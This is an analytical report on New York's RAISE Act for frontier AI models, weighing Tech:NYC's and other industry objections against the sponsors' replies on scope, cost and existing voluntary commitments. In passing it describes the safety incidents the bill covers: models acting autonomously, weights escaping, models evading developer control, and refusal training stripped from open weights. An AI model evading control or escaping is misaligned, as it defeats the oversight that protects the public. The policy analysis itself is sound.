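# How Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes answered Tech:NYC's objections to New York's RAISE Act

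## The bill, its sponsors and Tech:NYC's objections

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a state law on the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or committing serious crimes on its own. The legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 under an agreement that changed its text. Six days after the June vote, Julie Samuels, the head of the trade group Tech:NYC, said that the RAISE Act and several other bills would make the state lose its lead in AI. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, maintained that their bill applied only to the largest developers and wrote into law what some of those companies had already promised.

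Bores represents a district in Manhattan and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade before entering politics. He holds a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning, and in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* he called himself the first Democrat in New York "at any level" with a degree in the subject. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he spent several years at the data company Palantir and then worked at startups, including one that used AI models to help banks fight money laundering. Gounardes represents a district in Brooklyn and had earlier gotten measures to protect children online passed despite heavy lobbying from social media companies.

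Tech:NYC represents New York's technology industry in debates over state policy. The group supported some state action on AI, and in May 2025 it welcomed the state budget, including a $90 million expansion of the Empire AI research consortium (Tech:NYC, 2025). In the same statement Samuels, the group's president and chief executive, called for "balanced, common-sense regulations that won't stifle growth".

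### What the bill required

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is five pages long. It imposes duties on a "large developer", meaning a company that has trained a frontier model (one above set thresholds of computation and cost) and has spent over $100 million on computing to train such models.

Nearly everything in the bill depends on the term "critical harm", which means harm that a large developer's model causes or "materially" enables and that either kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does $1 billion or more in damage. The harm must also result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.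 If a person misuses the model, the harm counts against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put in place a written safety plan, which the bill calls a "safety and security protocol". The plan had to:

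- describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would reduce the risk of critical harm;
- describe cybersecurity measures against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- explain in detail how the company tests for unreasonable risk, and for whether the model could evade its developer's control or help to create another frontier model;
- name senior staff responsible for compliance.

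The developer then had to publish the plan, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to review the plan every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill's definition of "deploy" covered both a company's own use of a model and its release to others, but not use for training or evaluation.

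The bill also forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The clause makes no reference to tests, so a company that tested badly and found no such risk could still break it. Transformer describes the clause more narrowly, as a bar on releasing a model when the company's own tests find such a risk. The bill required no licence or approval, so the developer would make the first judgment and the attorney general could challenge it in court. The bill also left "unreasonable" undefined. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", a problem in many laws.

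Developers had to report safety incidents to the same two state offices within 72 hours of learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. An incident was either an actual critical harm or one of four lesser events: a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), a critical failure of its controls, or unauthorized use. The lesser events counted only if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which excluded everyday malfunctions. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

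The attorney general could seek a court order and, depending on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. The act did not give private citizens a right to sue.

### From the first draft to the June text

Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024, incorporated their edits, and circulated another version in December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the same subject, in September 2024, and Bores was trying to avoid the same outcome. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of a January 2025 article from MIT Technology Review, describes the draft, which was then unpublished. The draft included safety plans, outside audits of those plans, and protection for whistleblowers, but left out SB 1047's new government board,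 public computing cluster, and requirement that companies be able to shut their models down completely. Bores also exempted universities and added protection for smaller companies, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*.

The Assembly received the bill on March 5, 2025 (Open States, *A 6453*, 2025), and the Senate received it on March 27. Both houses then amended it twice. The Assembly printed its "A" version on May 16 and the Senate printed its own on June 3. Both printed the "B" version on June 9, three days before the vote. The Senate's March text, its "A" print and the version that passed differ as follows.

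| | March 2025 | "A" print | "B" print (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly third-party audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat | 5% and 15% of the compute cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| Safety plan before training, for a company about to become a large developer | Yes, with publication | Yes, sent to the state only | No |
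| Contract terms that shift the developer's liability to customers | Void | Void | No rule |
| Autonomous AI conduct counts if it involves | "limited human intervention" | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm by a human misuser counts if the developer's activities | made it substantially easier or more likely | made it substantially easier or more likely | were a substantial factor in a foreseeable and preventable harm |

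Most of these changes favoured the developers, but the change to the fines helped only some of them. The new fixed maximums equal the old percentage-based ones for a company that spent $200 million on computing for its frontier models. They are higher for companies that spent less and lower for those that spent more, so the biggest spenders gained most.

In May, Bores and Gounardes's *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* had listed four "simple responsibilities" for AI companies: have a safety plan, have a third party audit it, disclose critical safety incidents, and protect employees or contractors who flag risks. The June 9 print kept only the plan and the disclosures. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports Bores's explanation that "most (if not all)" of the conduct covered by the whistleblower section already fell under the New York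 Labor Law. The loss of the audit probably mattered more. The March and "A" texts would have given an outside auditor access to unredacted material every year and made the developer publish the findings. Without the audit, the company itself and the attorney general would have to check whether the company followed its plan.

Some objections fit the earlier texts better than the one that passed. In Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, investors warned that qualified AI auditors barely existed and that an audit mandate would cause "severe bottlenecks". That was a serious objection to the March bill, but it doesn't apply to the June one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill on June 17, five days after it passed. It complained that the bill would remove legal protections developers use to manage their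 responsibility for what third parties do with their tools. This seems to refer to the rule voiding certain contract terms, which legislators had already deleted. CCIA's broader worry about third-party misuse still applied, but the June text had considerably narrowed developers' exposure.

### Passage, and a second chance to amend

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, with Senator Cooney voting against it, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). Explaining his vote, Gounardes said that no law yet required AI companies to have a safety plan, and that the heads of some of those companies were warning of the technology's dangers. He called the bill a "significant first step". The Assembly passed it the same day.

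The bill then waited almost six months before reaching the governor on December 9 (Open States, *S 6953*, 2025). The delay left time for chapter amendments, a New York practice in which the governor and the legislature agree on changes to a bill that has already passed, the governor signs it, and the legislature enacts the changes afterwards. Bores told Tech Brew that the governor therefore "isn't just in a binary choice of signing or vetoing". Opponents had lost the vote in June, but they could still push for changes to the wording. Hochul used the procedure, and according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), her amendments brought the act closer to California's September 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53.

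### What Samuels said

Tech:NYC's June 18 statement (2025) is three paragraphs long and covers the end of the legislative session. Samuels wrote that the legislature had passed "several bills — including the RAISE Act" that were "well-intentioned" but would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". MultiState counted four other AI bills that passed in the same session, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New York Poised to Be at the Forefront of AI Regulation* (2025) also put the number awaiting Hochul at five. Samuels did not say which criticisms applied to which bill and cited no clause of the RAISE Act, so some of the criticisms below may have had little to do with it.

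Her first claim was that the bills would "impose heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially startups and smaller companies". Whether this is true of the RAISE Act depends almost entirely on who counts as a large developer.

She also said the bills would prevent finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest AI. The RAISE Act gives a bank or a hospital no duties merely for using someone else's model, so any such effect would be indirect, most likely because developers kept their best models out of New York. Samuels did not make that argument, but the AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, did. Andrews reports in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the association told legislative leaders companies would probably not offer advanced models in the state.

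Samuels concluded from these two claims that New York would be at a "competitive disadvantage on the global stage", in technology and in the other industries "core to our identity". The statement's only evidence is a recent ranking of New York City as the world's second-best startup ecosystem, which shows that the state has a strong startup sector to lose but not that the bill would harm it.

Samuels only implied the last objection. She wrote that Tech:NYC supports regulation that "reflects the realities of how this tech is built and tested" and that "this legislation misses the mark", but she did not say which realities the legislature had missed. The AI Alliance again gave a fuller version in its letter, arguing that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and that the safety plan would add "layers of busy work" without clear standards for what would satisfy the law.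 Of the four objections, this one bears most directly on the text of the RAISE Act, which does not define "unreasonable risk".

### Whom the sponsors were answering

The sponsors' best-known defence of the bill, the May op-ed, came out before Samuels' statement, so it cannot be a reply. Their later remarks had other targets. Bores had "blunter words" for a coalition of smaller technology interests, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Speaking to Transformer, he criticized venture capital groups in California that had declined to comment on his drafts and then spent money to kill the bill. In August, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that "we've been told" such safeguards were bad for business or impossible to follow, without saying who had told them.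 None of these replies names Tech:NYC or Samuels. They answer her claims only where the rest of the industry was making the same argument, as it plainly was on startups and compliance costs.

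## Does the bill bind only the largest developers?

The sponsors' main answer on startups was that small companies would have nothing to comply with. In their May 2025 op-ed, Bores and Gounardes wrote that the bill "imposes no burden on any academic or startup". As an argument, the reply goes like this:

1. The bill places duties only on large developers.
2. No startup or university is a large developer.
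3. So the bill does not burden startups or universities.

Premise 1 is true of the text that passed, and Premise 2 is true except for a few well-funded companies. Even if both were entirely true, the conclusion would need more support, because a law can raise a startup's costs without imposing any duties on it.

### The definitions

The bill as passed, published by the New York State Senate, counts two kinds of model as frontier models:

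- a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), with a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a model of that size, with a compute cost above $5 million.

Knowledge distillation here means using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. To be a large developer, a company must also have spent $100 million on compute across all its frontier models. Anyone who trains a single $100 million model therefore qualifies, and the spending condition matters only for companies that have only distilled models.

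"Compute cost" covers only the final training run, not salaries, data, failed experiments or smaller research runs. The developer calculates the figure itself, using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, so a lab with its own chips or free computing credits can't use its lower actual cost. The March text, published by the New York State Senate, had referred to computing used "in training a model", which a court could have read to include earlier runs.

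Opponents missed this change, or ignored it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, urged New Yorkers to ask for a veto because "every startup will eventually be covered". According to its *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the $100 million accumulates over a company's whole life and includes all its research. The spending does accumulate, as Bores confirmed in an interview about the March text, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*. But spending on research or on models below the frontier thresholds doesn't count, so a startup could train a $2 million model every year for a century without getting any closer to $100 million.

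The sponsors sometimes paraphrased the bill loosely too. Their op-ed described companies that spend "hundreds of millions of dollars annually" on the most advanced systems. The bill has no annual spending test, and a single final training run costing $101 million would be enough to bring a developer under it if the run also used more than 10^26 operations. Bores was much more accurate in June, when he wrote that the bill applied to companies spending over $100 million on compute for the "final training runs of frontier models".

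In the interview, Bores estimated that the bill would cover a single-digit number of companies, or perhaps slightly more. He said almost all of them were publicly traded, "with some extremely well funded exceptions". Those exceptions are a problem for premise 2. The bill doesn't mention startups, and it has no test of a company's revenue, age or number of employees.

### Four invented companies

| Company | Has it trained a frontier model? | Has it spent over $100 million on frontier models? | Is it a large developer? |
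|---|---|---|---|
| An app startup using another firm's model | No | No | No |
| A lab with no revenue and one $150 million training run | Yes, if the run passed 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| A firm that spends $6 million distilling a model of the $100 million kind | Yes | No | No |
| A university doing academic research | Possibly | Possibly | No, because of the academic exemption |

App startups are by far the most common case. The investors' letter in Empire Report counted over 2,000 AI startups in New York City and $27 billion of investment in the city's AI companies since 2019. That averages about $13.5 million per startup for all purposes over several years, less than a seventh of what a company must spend on final training runs alone for the bill to cover it. Investment is uneven, and a few of these companies could afford a very large run. For nearly all the others, the Chamber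 of Progress, a technology trade group, was wrong to call the bill "an eviction notice", as reported in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

The lab with no revenue is the real counterexample to the op-ed. It would owe every duty in the bill before earning anything, and it could be fined up to $10 million for a first violation, one-fifteenth of what it spent on the training run. The March formula would have capped that fine at $7.5 million. The governor's rewrite later removed such labs from the top category by requiring annual revenue above $500 million, as the amended text from the New York State Senate shows.

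The distillation rule is weaker than either side suggested. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he had included it largely in response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model had surprised the industry. He thought that model would not be covered, because the OpenAI model he believed it had learned from was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but that a future equivalent available in New York would face all the bill's requirements. That is true only if its maker has also spent over $100 million on frontier models. At $6 million each, it would have to distil 17 of them. Bores made a similar calculation in the same interview, with 20 distillations at $5 million each, and stressed that nobody below $100 million was covered. The $5 million threshold applies to a model, and the company must still meet the larger one, so the figure does not prove, as the American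 Innovators Network claimed, that the bill reached far more organizations than its headline threshold suggested. In practice the rule would mostly extend the duties of companies that were already large developers to their smaller models.

The bill exempts a university only "to the extent" that it is doing academic research. It would not exempt a commercial project of the same size or an independent nonprofit laboratory.

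The bill could also cover a small company that buys a frontier model. If a developer transfers full intellectual property rights in the model and keeps none, the buyer becomes the large developer, however little it has spent on training. A startup that bought a failed lab's best model this way would take on the lab's duties. This would probably be rare. Downloading an open model wouldn't trigger the provision, because the original developer normally keeps some rights.

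### The exchange with Anthropic

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, brought up smaller companies in a social media thread in June 2025, after the bill had passed. He acknowledged improvements to the bill but listed four remaining concerns, only one of which was really about who the bill covered. Bores replied publicly.

Clark wrote that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores answered that the bill applied only to a "very small, highly-resourced group" and that courts typically keep maximum fines for severe violations. Gounardes told TechCrunch that Anthropic's criticism "misses the mark", since he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. The bill's text mostly supports the sponsors, because it requires the penalty to depend on severity. But it sets no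 lower maximum for paperwork errors, so Clark's worry makes some sense for a company like the lab with no revenue, though not for one that most people would call small.

Clark also found some key definitions so broad or unclear that developers would have trouble knowing how to comply. The sponsors' point about scope doesn't address this, because a company that knows the bill covers it still has to know what to do. In the earlier interview, Bores had said that law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that exact instructions for AI developers could be out of date in six months. He added that about as many commenters had asked for less detail as for more. That may show the wording was a fair compromise, but it doesn't clarify which risks are unreasonable. Bores's example of an unreasonable plan, one stating that the company doesn't care about safety, is too obvious to help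 much.

Clark predicted "lots of unnecessary over-reporting" under the 72-hour deadline for safety incidents because the bill defined an incident so broadly. Bores replied that financial companies already had the same deadline for cyber incidents and that the first report could be short. He had also told The Cognitive Revolution that an employee forgetting to log out would not count as an incident, while China stealing a model's code would. The comparison with finance works well for the length of the deadline but less well for the decision to report, because a bank can usually recognize a break-in more easily than an AI developer can recognize evidence that the risk of a catastrophe has increased. A cautious company might well report too much, though each report would take little work because it needs only three short items.

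Clark's last concern was that a company might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state took action. The bill contains no right to correct faults first, and Bores acknowledged this and defended the choice. He wrote that combining such a right with enforcement by the attorney general would be "effectively toothless" and could lead to uneven enforcement. His position is reasonable when a single violation might contribute to mass deaths, but it is harder to defend when a plan is missing a paragraph. The attorney general could choose not to sue over the paragraph, but the company would have to rely on that restraint.

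Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53 and praised its exemptions for "startups and smaller companies". The company and the RAISE Act's sponsors therefore agreed that a bill should exempt such companies, but they disagreed about whether the RAISE Act did.

### Startups that build on other companies' models

A startup with no duties under the bill could still suffer if its supplier raised prices, delayed new models or stopped offering them. Opponents made versions of this argument in three letters to legislative leaders.

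The investors' letter of May 29 is the weakest on this point. Its signatories, who included partners at Union Square Ventures and several other firms, mostly predicted direct harm, writing that "individual developers and smaller teams" would struggle to release open-source models without prohibitive legal and financial risks. But the bill's duties did not apply to individual developers even under the March text, which already contained the $100 million condition. The investors had a better point when they called open-source development a "vital pipeline" of innovation and talent, since a large developer's decision to stop releasing models would affect everyone who builds on them.

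Eight trade associations and policy groups and one individual described the mechanism more clearly in a letter on the earlier text, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They argued that reviews before release would delay new models, causing "a slowdown of the entire AI stack", meaning the models and all the products that depend on them. They also expected companies to hesitate before offering advanced tools in New York. But they blamed the annual audits, which the final text no longer contained, and a possible approval requirement, which neither the March text nor the final one included. The remaining steps before release would take time, but much less than waiting for an outside body.

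The best-known estimate of how much the remaining work could add to the price of a model came from an opponent of the bill. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart summed up the first year as roughly one full-time employee. Bores cited the figure himself, telling the Assembly during the floor debate that an opposition memo had estimated one employee.

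Both men relied heavily on language models' guesses, and Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the real costs were unpredictable. The estimate also assumed audits, so it probably overstates the paperwork in the final bill, but it leaves out the cost of a delayed release or a lawsuit. Still, at an assumed $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, less than 0.6% of the smallest training budget that could make a company a large developer. If the estimate is even roughly right, paperwork alone would hardly change what a startup or a hospital pays for AI.

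The argument about withheld models is stronger. The AI Alliance (2025) made it on June 10, one day after the final print. When a company releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download and alter them, and the company can't monitor users or withdraw the model. The Alliance argued that developers could not foresee and prevent misuse under those conditions, so they would stop releasing large open models or forbid New York companies to use them. Startups would then "either pay more for something they could otherwise get for free" or use worse models.

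Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who broadly supported the bill, had raised much the same problem with Bores. A developer such as Meta can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with more training. Bores replied that the bill was neutral between open and closed models, and that companies asking for rules based on risk could not reasonably demand that regulators ignore the risks of open release. He also thought the bill would not change what companies did. As far as he could tell, no existing product came near the threshold for critical harm, and any board should already want to avoid causing such harm. If open development started to shut down, he said, the legislature could amend the law.

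This is a good answer for the models of early 2025, but it is less reassuring for later ones, because Labenz expected models that could meaningfully help with a biological weapon within one or two generations. The bill might well prevent the release of an open model that dangerous, and startups then couldn't use it. The sponsors would presumably accept that, since preventing such releases was a purpose of the bill. They should worry instead that a developer will withhold a fairly safe model because it can't predict how the attorney general will interpret "unreasonable risk". The narrower June wording on human misuse reduced that danger, but the AI Alliance complained that its concepts of foreseeable and preventable misuse were untested. Courts have long used foreseeability in negligence cases, but they have rarely had to apply it to open AI models.

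The association's other complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would eventually cover every startup. It argued that counting operations was a poor measure of risk, because more efficient methods would produce powerful models with less computing. If so, the bill would miss some dangerous models and place no duties on their developers. That is a serious objection to how well the bill would protect the public, but it suggests a lighter burden on small developers.

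Little evidence yet shows whether startups will pay more or lose access, because the amended act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in February that, because New York's rules now closely matched California's, developers were "not yet facing the substantial additional compliance burden" that supporters of a single federal law had predicted. That is mildly reassuring about costs, but it concerns the amended act, not the June bill that Samuels criticized.

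The sponsors' reply rebuts most of Samuels' claim about "heavy compliance burdens" on startups and smaller companies. The exceptions are companies that can pay for a $100 million training run or that buy a frontier model outright. Banks, advertising agencies and hospitals have no duties as mere users of AI, but the reply doesn't show that they would keep getting the best models on the same terms. Tech:NYC's statement was about whether they could adopt "the latest in AI innovation". Bores and Gounardes had argued in the op-ed that rules for the biggest companies would help smaller startups compete. That may be true of startups that compete with the large developers, but most startups are customers of those developers and gain nothing from their extra costs. Whether those costs would be large enough to keep models out of New York depends on how much the bill required beyond what the developers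 were already doing.

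## Does the bill only write existing promises into law?

The sponsors also argued that the bill would add little cost for the companies it does bind, because the leading developers had already promised to write safety plans and test their models. Some had fallen short of those promises, and a legal minimum for all of them would mean that no company could gain an advantage by doing less safety work. Bores told Andrews that the bill held developers to "even less than what they promised".

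The more fully companies were already keeping their promises, the less the law would cost them and the less it would change. The sponsors can claim both a low cost and a real effect only if companies differ, with the careless ones paying more to comply than the careful ones. Bores seems to have meant roughly this when he wrote, in a passage that Rinehart quotes, that the act would not require many changes from "the vast majority" of AI companies, but would ensure that none had an economic incentive to abandon its safety plan.

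### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made that July. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They agreed to "red-team" major new models, which means having staff and outside experts attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models and publish a report on each significant new model that included its safety evaluations. Other commitments covered topics such as watermarks, bias and rewards for people who find flaws.

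The companies intended these promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect, and the White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations. That makes it awkward for a company that signed to oppose binding rules altogether, though the signatories may well have expected Congress to write them.

Sixteen organisations made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model below the thresholds.

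| Duty in the bill as passed | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | No single plan, but public reports on new models | Yes |
| Describe tests for severe risks | Yes, with outside experts taking part in the tests | Yes, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| Protect models against theft | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, for unreleased weights |
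| Make named senior staff responsible | No | Partly: assign "roles, responsibilities" |
| Review the plan every year | No | Continuous review, with no fixed date |
| Keep test records for five years after a model's use ends | No | No |
| Not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes, by the company's own thresholds |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No, only general information sharing | No, only sharing with national governments "as appropriate" |
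| Face fines and court orders | No | No |

Bores was right about the number of tasks. The bill doesn't require outside testers, published test results, watermarks or research on bias, all of which companies promised in 2023.

He was less right about the legal risk. No company had promised to pay fines, or to tell New York officials about an incident within three days. The bill's ban on release resembled a commitment companies made in Seoul, but under that commitment each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model exceeded them. Under the bill, the attorney general could dispute that judgment in court. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that this gives the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over what counts as an unreasonable risk. That is somewhat overstated, because the attorney general would have to persuade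 a judge, but it identifies the biggest difference between the bill and the promises. The Seoul signatories had even reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publicly explained why. A promise that a company can interpret and revise itself carries less legal risk than the same words in a law that the attorney general can enforce.

The reply also fails for companies that never made such promises, because the bill's duties would be new to them. The original lists of signatories include neither DeepSeek nor Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer gave as a likely example of a developer that trains large models without earning revenue. The sponsors could fairly call their absence a reason to have a law, since the promises don't bind companies that didn't make them.

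In November 2025 Bores described the bill to Tech Brew as regulation "as light-touch as" telling a company to design its own safety plan and stick to it. The bill awaiting signature at the time went further, because it required the plan to be reasonable and its release ban applied regardless of the plan. The governor's rewrite removed the ban, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), so his description fits the amended law better. Under that law, companies choose their own methods and standards and must then keep to them, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

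### Did the companies break their promises?

Bores told Transformer that the bill was a response to companies failing to live up to the spirit of the 2023 commitments. He said they weren't doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, which report a model's tests and risks. The article names no company or model.

The most thorough evidence comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk in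 the red-teaming commitment.

These figures may make the companies look worse than they were. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish any apart from the reports on new models. A company may have excellent security and sensibly not publish the details. The average also includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not the frontier developers Bores had in mind. The six highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, averaged 74%, but none had a perfect score, and Meta scored zero on protecting model weights.

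Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) describes a more concrete lapse. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

Bores's charge has some support, though more of the evidence concerns disclosure than proven neglect of safety. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, which the bill would have required their safety plans to cover. But it required neither safety cards nor government testing before release. Gounardes (2025) told the public in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that companies would have to publish "risk evaluations", but the bill's text makes them publish how they test and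 keep the results on file. The sponsors asked for less than the companies had promised, so some of the broken promises would have remained unenforced.

### The race to shorten safety tests

Bores attributed the lapses to competition. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he imagined two companies. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then cuts testing to three months for its next model, and later to two months and then one. Both might prefer that everyone test for six months, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Bores added that labs were already shortening their evaluations, but he did not name them.

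A law could end this race by making six months of testing compulsory for everyone, but the RAISE Act sets no minimum length for testing and prescribes no particular tests. B could write a plan with three months of testing, and A could copy it. The bill does stop a company that has written six months into its plan from quietly doing three. Bores had given The Cognitive Revolution an example that suits the bill better, in which a company falls two months behind its rivals and is tempted to "just skip this test". That would probably be a violation, because the bill requires the company to implement its plan. The company could change the plan instead, but it would have to publish any material change, and the attorney general could ask the reason for it.

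Beyond that, the main limit on a thin plan is the requirement that protections be reasonable. A court might well look at industry practice to decide what is reasonable. If it did, a general decline in testing would lower the legal standard too.

The fines would not always exceed what a company gains by launching early, either. Suppose a three-month lead is worth $50 million to company B. Even if the attorney general were certain to win the maximum $10 million for a first violation, B would still come out $40 million ahead. A court order is the greater threat, because a judge could make B withdraw the model until it had finished testing, and B would then lose its lead. Bores's example supports compulsory testing more than it supports his bill.

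### The cybersecurity precedent

Bores cited cybersecurity rules as evidence that minimum standards work. New York set cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and the SHIELD Act of 2019 imposed data security duties on any business handling New Yorkers' information. According to Bores, these laws require companies to run a security programme, document it and notify the authorities of breaches. He wrote that the attorney general had won settlements and lawsuits against companies that failed to comply, and that the rules "formalized what responsible companies already do".

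The 2017 rules are a good parallel for the safety plan and the incident reports. The state later built on this connection by giving rulemaking authority under the final law to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which wrote those rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The cybersecurity comparison is a poor parallel for the release ban, which has no equivalent in Bores's account of those laws. By 2017 security staff had decades of break-ins to learn from, so a regulator could tell a serious programme from a token one. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, and the White House commitments described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The settlements show that the state enforced its rules. Bores's claim that New Yorkers' data was safer as a result is plausible, but he gave no figures on breaches.

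### The European code

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and developers began signing it. On August 21 Gounardes and Bores wrote that "dozens of major developers" had signed, and said this showed that it was "always a lie" to call such safeguards bad for business or impossible to follow.

Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, counted about 26 signatories on August 1, so "dozens" was generous. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but many of the others were much smaller. The code's chapter on safety and security resembles the RAISE Act, but its chapters on transparency and copyright do not. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most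 advanced models". For most signatories, then, signing did not show whether they could meet rules on severe risks.

The best evidence for the sponsors was Elon Musk's xAI, which they didn't mention. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU's AI code of practice, the part most like their bill. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Euronews (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complaining of "legal uncertainties for model developers", which is close to what opponents disliked about "unreasonable risk" in the New York bill.

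It is harder to infer anything about cost from companies' decisions to sign the code. The code helps them comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that signs may have chosen the cheapest way to obey a law it can't avoid, so its signature doesn't show that compliance costs little. Google signed while warning that the act and the code "risk slowing down" AI in Europe.

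The signatures show that several of the largest developers thought they could meet rules on severe risks. That fairly answers the AI Alliance's claim that the RAISE Act's requirements were an "impossible burden", at least where developers keep control of their models. The signatures also suggest that a company already doing the European work could reuse much of it in New York. They do not show that the combined burden is small, or that New York's release ban would be easy to apply.

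### Does the bill duplicate what companies already do?

The American Innovators Network argued that many developers already follow internal safety protocols, so the act "duplicates existing safeguards but adds bureaucracy". In saying so, the network concedes the first half of the sponsors' argument. Its objection is also hard to reconcile with its claim, on the same page, that the bill would crush startups with compliance burdens. Developers that already have safeguards should need fairly little work to describe them to the state, and the law would still change what developers without them do.

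Rinehart made a better version of the objection. He pointed out that leading companies were moving towards content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring outside the model, and concluded that the market was "already outpacing the regulatory framework". But the bill requires "reasonable protections and procedures" without specifying their form, so a company could include filters and monitoring in its plan. Rinehart also asked why a company whose safeguards work should have to keep test records for five years. But nobody can be sure safeguards work until something goes wrong, and investigators would then want to know whether the company ran the tests it had described.

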